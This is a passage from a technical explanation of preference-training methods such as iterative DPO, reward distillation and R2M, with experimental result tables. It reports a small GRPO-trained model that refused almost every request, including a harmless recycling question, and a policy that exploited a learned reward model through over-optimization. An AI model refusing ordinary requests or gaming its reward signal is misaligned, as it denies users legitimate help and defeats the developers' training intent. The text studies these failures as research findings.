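Iterative DPO trains the policy in rounds. In each round, the policy responds to prompts, usually new ones, and then trains on the responses a reward model judges best and worst. Online DPO, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes it, creates new pairs at every training step. Neither needs PPO's critic. By the earlier estimate, online DPO with 8-billion-parameter networks takes roughly 160 GB of memory, the same as GRPO and 16 GB more than ordinary DPO.

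Zhang and colleagues measured the benefit of the extra work. Their 2.8-billion-parameter policies learned from comparisons on about 4,700 prompts, and a larger reward model served as the ground truth. In each of three rounds of iterative DPO, the policy generated eight responses per prompt for a third of the prompts. The researchers also repeated the experiment with some of the labels reversed at random. The table gives average win rates against the starting model's responses and the preferred responses in the dataset.

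| Method | Training time | Original labels | 30% reversed | 45% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.92 hours | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| DPO variant that matches a reward model's scores | 1.54 hours | 64.6% | 55.3% | 37.8% |
| DP3O, which uses a preference model's probabilities | 1.55 hours | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| Iterative DPO, two rounds | – | 61.8% | 44.2% | 12.8% |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 2.67 hours | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

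Iterative DPO did best with the original labels, but it took almost three times as long as DPO and was still slightly behind DPO after two rounds. The methods used the same comparisons but different amounts of computation. More training on the old pairs might have helped DPO a little, although in the summarization experiments of Swamy and colleagues, a second pass through the data helped less than adding a reward model.

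With 45% of the labels reversed, iterative DPO made the policy much worse than the starting model. A response that the judge would choose 73% of the time then wins only about 52% of the recorded comparisons, so the reward model has little to learn from. Picking the best and worst of eight responses probably adds to the problem, since it favours responses with the largest scoring errors. Plain DPO still slightly improved on the starting model because it did not use the reward model's scores.

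### When the reward model is too weak

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* that a learned reward model can do harm even when the labels are clean. They trained Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 120,000 prompts, using Nemotron-4-340B-RM, a large NVIDIA reward model, as the true judge. For the online runs, they used a loss related to DPO that trains the policy's implicit rewards to match the scores of its new responses. The table shows how often each trained model beat its starting model.

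| Training | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO on the judge's comparisons | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| Online, scored by the judge itself | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| Online, scored by a reward model learned from the comparisons | 57.3% | 52.9% |

The learned reward model's scores kept rising while the judge's scores fell, which is over-optimization. Stopping earlier would probably not have closed the gap, because the researchers had already chosen the checkpoint with the best judge scores on separate prompts.

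This result is hard to reconcile with those of Zhang and Swamy, whose learned reward models improved policies without any new judgements. Sun and colleagues used a simple method to train their reward model and did not try to improve it, so a better one might have reversed the result. Their model was also trained to imitate a judge with 340 billion parameters, which may be harder than imitating Zhang and colleagues' smaller judge. At the least, the experiment shows that fresh responses can't make up for a poor reward model.

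Another question is whether online DPO and similar methods do better than ordinary reinforcement learning with the same scorer. *DDO-RM* points out that beating DPO is weak evidence for a method with a reward model, since DPO does not have one. A fairer test would compare the method with PPO, using the same reward model, prompts and number of generated responses for both. Sun and colleagues came close to this when they compared their online loss with RLOO, using the true judge for both. The two had nearly equal win rates at 8 billion parameters (78.6% and 77.9%). At 70 billion, their loss won 85.7% of the time and RLOO 78.5%, but they ran each method only once at that size, and RLOO's training became unstable partway through. Lanchantin and colleagues also found that online DPO and GRPO performed similarly in their chat and mathematics experiments.

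### Collecting new judgements

A method can be called "online" because its policy generates new responses during training or because it obtains new preference judgements during training. In an introduction to preference training, Guo and Xiong argue that the second sense is the important one. By that definition, PPO with a frozen reward model is offline, even though its policy keeps generating new responses.

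New judgements help because a better policy produces responses that the starting model rarely would. People's comparisons of these responses train the reward model to distinguish good answers from very good ones. Sun and colleagues simulated this by having the true judge score new responses in each round. After three rounds, their online method beat the 70-billion-parameter starting model on 93.8% of a separate set of prompts, up from 85.5% after one round. Offline training also improved when the judge labelled a new dataset for each round, and its disadvantage against the online method shrank.

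A trained policy tends to give less varied answers, so developers may have to work to collect informative pairs of responses. Guo and Xiong describe how Anthropic sampled responses from models saved at different stages of training, and how Meta used several variants of Llama 2 with different amounts of randomness. The sampling method in *PILAF* (2025) chooses new pairs for iterative DPO more deliberately. It started from the same policy as the competing methods and ended with the best balance between high reward and low drift.

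### Matching a reward model's scores

Developers can also use a reward model without having the policy write anything new. In reward distillation, the method proposed in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, they first train a reward model on the comparisons and score every response in the dataset once. They then train the policy to make the following quantity small for each pair:

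loss = (reward gap − implicit reward gap)²

If the reward model scores one response 1 point above another and β is 0.5, the policy should raise the odds of the higher-scoring response by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and then stop. DPO would keep raising the odds if the pair had only one recorded choice. IPO also stops at a target, but it uses the same target for every pair, however much better the preferred response is.

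The paper proves that distilling the true reward leads to the best policy for the objective that RLHF and DPO share, if the data covers every possible response. Real data never covers every response, and scoring only the recorded pairs doesn't fix this. In the earlier example, matching the reward gap between A and B leaves the probability of C undetermined. But the reward model can also score pairs that no person has compared, so developers can easily add pairs that include C. The reward model can also be larger than the policy, because the finished system does not use it.

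Distillation also copies the reward model's errors, so the paper adds a cautious version that uses several reward models. The policy has to match at least one of them, and it is penalized for assigning low probability to responses that the reference policy would give.

To test this, the researchers built training sets of 30,000 summary comparisons in which the longer summary was preferred between 20% and 80% of the time. They trained five reward models on subsets with different preferences for length. Distillation did about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased data and significantly better on biased data, especially in its cautious form. However, the researchers knew that length was the problem and made their reward models differ in that respect. Developers who do not know which bias to look for could easily train five reward models that all share it.

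Other tests of distillation are less favourable. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, distillation beat DPO by only about one percentage point with the original labels. With larger models, on a length-corrected version of AlpacaEval 2, Mistral 7B's win rate was 16.6% with distillation and 15.1% with DPO, but Llama 3 8B's was 17.3% with distillation and 18.2% with DPO. DP3O, which mixes the recorded choices with a preference model's probabilities, reached 17.6% with Mistral and 19.3% with Llama. None of these methods avoided a drop in mathematics performance, a common side effect of preference training. The Llama model solved 46.3% of a set of school mathematics problems before training, 38.7% after DPO and 43.3% after DP3O.

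Sun and colleagues found no benefit even when they used the judge's exact scores. One of their losses is, for two responses, the same squared loss as in distillation. At 8 billion parameters, the model trained with it won 63.3% of comparisons, against 70.5% for DPO on the same pairs. Another loss that used the same scores reached 69.1%. This is most likely because their labels contained no random mistakes. Each pair consisted of the response the judge scored highest among several and a randomly chosen one, so it was safe for DPO to treat every label as correct. Scores should help more when the labels are noisy, and DP3O's lead over DPO grew from 5 to 10 percentage points when 30% of the labels were reversed.

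Another experiment, by Zhang and colleagues, suggests why fitting an explicit model first can filter out noise. They trained both kinds of reward on randomly reversed labels, starting from the same language model. The implicit reward could memorize the labels completely, while the explicit one stayed at chance. An explicit model that cannot memorize mistakes will not reproduce them as confident labels.

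Distillation is also fairly easy to inspect. Developers have every target score before they train the policy, so they can look for pairs where the reward model prefers the worse answer and correct them. With online DPO, they can inspect the reward model in advance but not the responses it will score.

### Adding ratings to comparisons

Some datasets record how good each response is as well as which one won. In UltraFeedback, for example, GPT-4 rated the responses. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, use such ratings in a loss they call RDPO:

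loss = −log σ(implicit reward gap − (β/β₁) × rating gap)

A smaller β₁ gives the ratings more weight. Suppose β and β₁ are equal and the implicit reward gap has reached 3. If the preferred response was rated only 0.5 points higher, the loss is 0.08, so further training changes the gap little. If it was rated 3 points higher, the loss is still 0.69, so training keeps widening the gap. Ordinary DPO would give both pairs a loss of 0.05.

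Ratings are most useful when one response is much better than the other. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people choose the better response 99.3% of the time if the reward gap is 5 and 99.8% of the time if it is 6. Telling these cases apart would take a great many comparisons, but only one accurate rating of each response. Viano and colleagues prove a general version of this. The number of comparisons that DPO's guarantee requires grows exponentially with the largest possible reward, and accurate ratings remove that exponential growth.

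A second method, ML-RDPO, adds the DPO loss to a distillation loss on the ratings. Because the two losses are separate, it can also learn from pairs without ratings. In one test it did better than DPO when only half the pairs had ratings.

The researchers tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on two chat benchmarks. RDPO had the highest win rate in three of the six tests and came second or third in the others. ML-RDPO won two. Both methods used GPT-4's ratings as well as the winner of each pair, while DPO used only the winner, so their advantage over DPO shows mainly that the ratings were useful. Distillation is a better comparison because it used the same ratings but not the choices, and it did worse.

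Inaccurate ratings can do little damage, depending on β₁. When Viano and colleagues swapped the two ratings in up to 30% of pairs, RDPO's results hardly changed with β₁ at 0.1, but quickly got worse with β₁ at 0.025. In theory, RDPO can always do about as well as DPO if β₁ is set correctly, but the correct value depends on how accurate the ratings are, which developers usually don't know. Viano and colleagues tried five values on one model and used the best one for the others.

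### Reusing a policy's implicit reward

A policy trained with DPO already defines a reward, so developers can use it to label new responses without training a separate scorer. It can also score parts of a response, because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens:

implicit reward = sum of β × log(π(token) / π_ref(token))

Suppose a solution has two steps and β is 1. If the policy is four times as likely as the reference to write the first step and half as likely to write the second, the steps score 1.39 and −0.69. An ordinary reward model would give only one score for the whole solution. PRIME, a method from 2025, uses such scores as step-by-step rewards in reinforcement learning.

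Labels from an implicit reward are easy to produce, but they seem to be worse than labels from an explicit model. In a small test by Lin and colleagues, iterative DPO improved a model less with implicit labels than with explicit ones. Zhang and colleagues also got a weaker policy when they replaced the explicit preference model in DP3O with an implicit one. These results are expected if, as Razin and colleagues found, implicit rewards depend heavily on exact wording, because new responses usually contain new wording. A policy that labels its own responses can also reinforce its own mistakes. For example, if it has wrongly learned to prefer long answers, it will label them as better and train itself to write more of them.

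### Updating the reward model along with the policy

A frozen reward model becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from the responses that people compared. R2M, the method in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, tries to prevent this by giving the reward model access to the policy's internal state:

1. The policy writes several responses to a prompt, and the program saves the activity of the policy's last layer for each one.
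2. A small added network combines this activity with the reward model's own representation of the response. The combined representation counts for more as training goes on.
3. The resulting scores train the policy with RLOO or GRPO.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses become a new pair, on which the added network and the reward model's output layer train. The rest of the reward model stays frozen, which keeps the extra computation small.

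R2M raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters from 28.4% to 34.5% with RLOO, and from 29.5% to 35.6% with GRPO. On summaries, it raised RLOO's win rate from 75.3% to 81.6%. Updating only the output layer, without using the policy's internal state, gave 31.0% on AlpacaEval 2 with RLOO. Replacing the internal state with random noise gave 25.4%, so the improvement does not come simply from a larger network.

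R2M collects no new human judgements and creates new pairs using its own scores. If the reward model favours padding, the padded response will usually win, and the update will strengthen the mistake. In the experiments, however, overall accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3% for the original reward model to 78.6% after training with the Llama policy. The policy's internal state presumably contains useful information about quality that the original reward model lacked. But testing on held-out comparisons could still miss a mistake that the policy and the reward model share.

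R2M also makes the reward model harder to inspect. A given response can get a different score after each policy update, so an audit before training does not show which scores the policy will later receive. Judged by the earlier tests for an explicit preference model, R2M loses much of the benefit of being able to freeze the reward model.

### Training on both signals at once

Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *f-GRPO & Beyond*, combine direct learning and reinforcement learning in a single objective:

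loss = λ × (loss on recorded preferences) + (1 − λ) × (loss on newly scored responses)

With λ at 1, the policy learns only from recorded responses. With λ at 0, it learns only from a reward model's scores of its new responses. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models to refuse harmful requests, using six mathematical versions of the objective. They then scored each model on a scale that gives equal weight to safety and general ability. Averaging their results over the six versions gives:

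| Training signal | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded preferences only (λ = 1) | 48.4 | 58.3 |
| Both (λ = 0.5) | 47.2 | 59.9 |
| Reward model only (λ = 0) | 30.0 | 45.1 |

Adding recorded preferences to reward-model training helped in every version and at both model sizes. One small model trained only with GRPO learned to refuse almost everything. Asked how recycling could reduce a person's carbon footprint, it replied that it could not give guidance that violates human rights. A model trained on both signals answered normally.

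Adding the reward model to direct learning made much less difference. It improved four of the six versions of the larger model and two of the six versions of the smaller one. The combination also had a data advantage, because the reward model had learned from other preference datasets that direct training did not use. Because the average gain at 7 billion parameters was so small, the experiment is better evidence that recorded preferences protect against a poor reward model than that a reward model improves on recorded preferences alone.

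### Planning only during training

A system can also use planning only during training, much as two-stage RLHF uses its reward model only then. AssistanceZero, the building assistant for Minecraft, did just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues switched its search off after training.

The main practical drawback of planning is that it can be very slow, as it was for the ReQueST agent. A trained policy avoids this because it can choose an action in one pass through its network. Training AssistanceZero still took a lot of computation, since it had to search before every action. The comparison with PPO also did not give the two methods equal computation, so it does not show that AssistanceZero learns more per hour of computing.

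The policy can lose some robustness when it runs without search. With search, a developer could change the assistant's next action by correcting its model of the person, but without search the policy would need more training first. The test without search also used the same kind of simulated person as the training did, so it does not show how well the policy works with someone who behaves differently. However, the assistant's network still predicts which blocks the person wants, so developers can read its estimate of the goal, while a policy trained with PPO alone provides no similar predictions.

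### What developers have published

Published recipes from 2022 to early 2025 combine these methods in several ways. The table draws on descriptions from Guo and Xiong, Sun and colleagues, and *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*.

| Model | How the policy learned | Where the signal came from |
|---|---|---|
| Early Claude (Anthropic, 2022) | PPO, repeated in rounds | Reward model retrained on new human comparisons |
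| Llama 2 (Meta, 2023) | Imitation of the highest-scoring responses, then PPO | Reward model trained on new human comparisons and public datasets |
| Llama 3 (Meta, 2024) | DPO, repeated in rounds | New human comparisons |
| Nemotron-4-340B (NVIDIA, 2024) | Direct learning that matches reward gaps | Reward model's scores of recorded responses |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct (NVIDIA, 2024) | RLOO | Reward model |
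| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek, 2025) | GRPO | Automatic checks of answers |

Llama 3 used direct learning, but people compared new responses for each round instead of relying on a fixed dataset. OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, also used DPO. DeepSeek-R1 avoided the problem of a weak reward model on tasks where a program could check the answer. Such checks can't determine which of two poems is better, so they replace a preference model only for some tasks.

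These recipes also differ in how strongly they penalize drift. InstructGPT's best β was about 0.02, while Anthropic used 0.001. Guo and Xiong suggest that Anthropic could use a weaker penalty because it seems to have collected new comparisons much more often, which would have corrected the reward model before the policy could exploit it for long. Anthropic also trained each new policy from the original starting model instead of continuing with the last one. Restarting was the most reliable option in the later experiments on repeated rounds of RLHF.

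A developer may have chosen its recipe because of its budget, existing software or available data. The models in the table also differ in size and training data, so comparing their quality reveals little about the methods. Sun and colleagues instead base their advice on controlled experiments. They recommend repeated online training for developers who have a strong reward model or an automatic check, and repeated offline training for those who can pay enough people to make new comparisons. They consider offline methods competitive for developers with only a fixed set of human comparisons, because the alternatives depend on how good a reward model those comparisons can produce. Their experiments covered only chat prompts and a simulated judge, and they did not compare the costs of human labels and extra computation.
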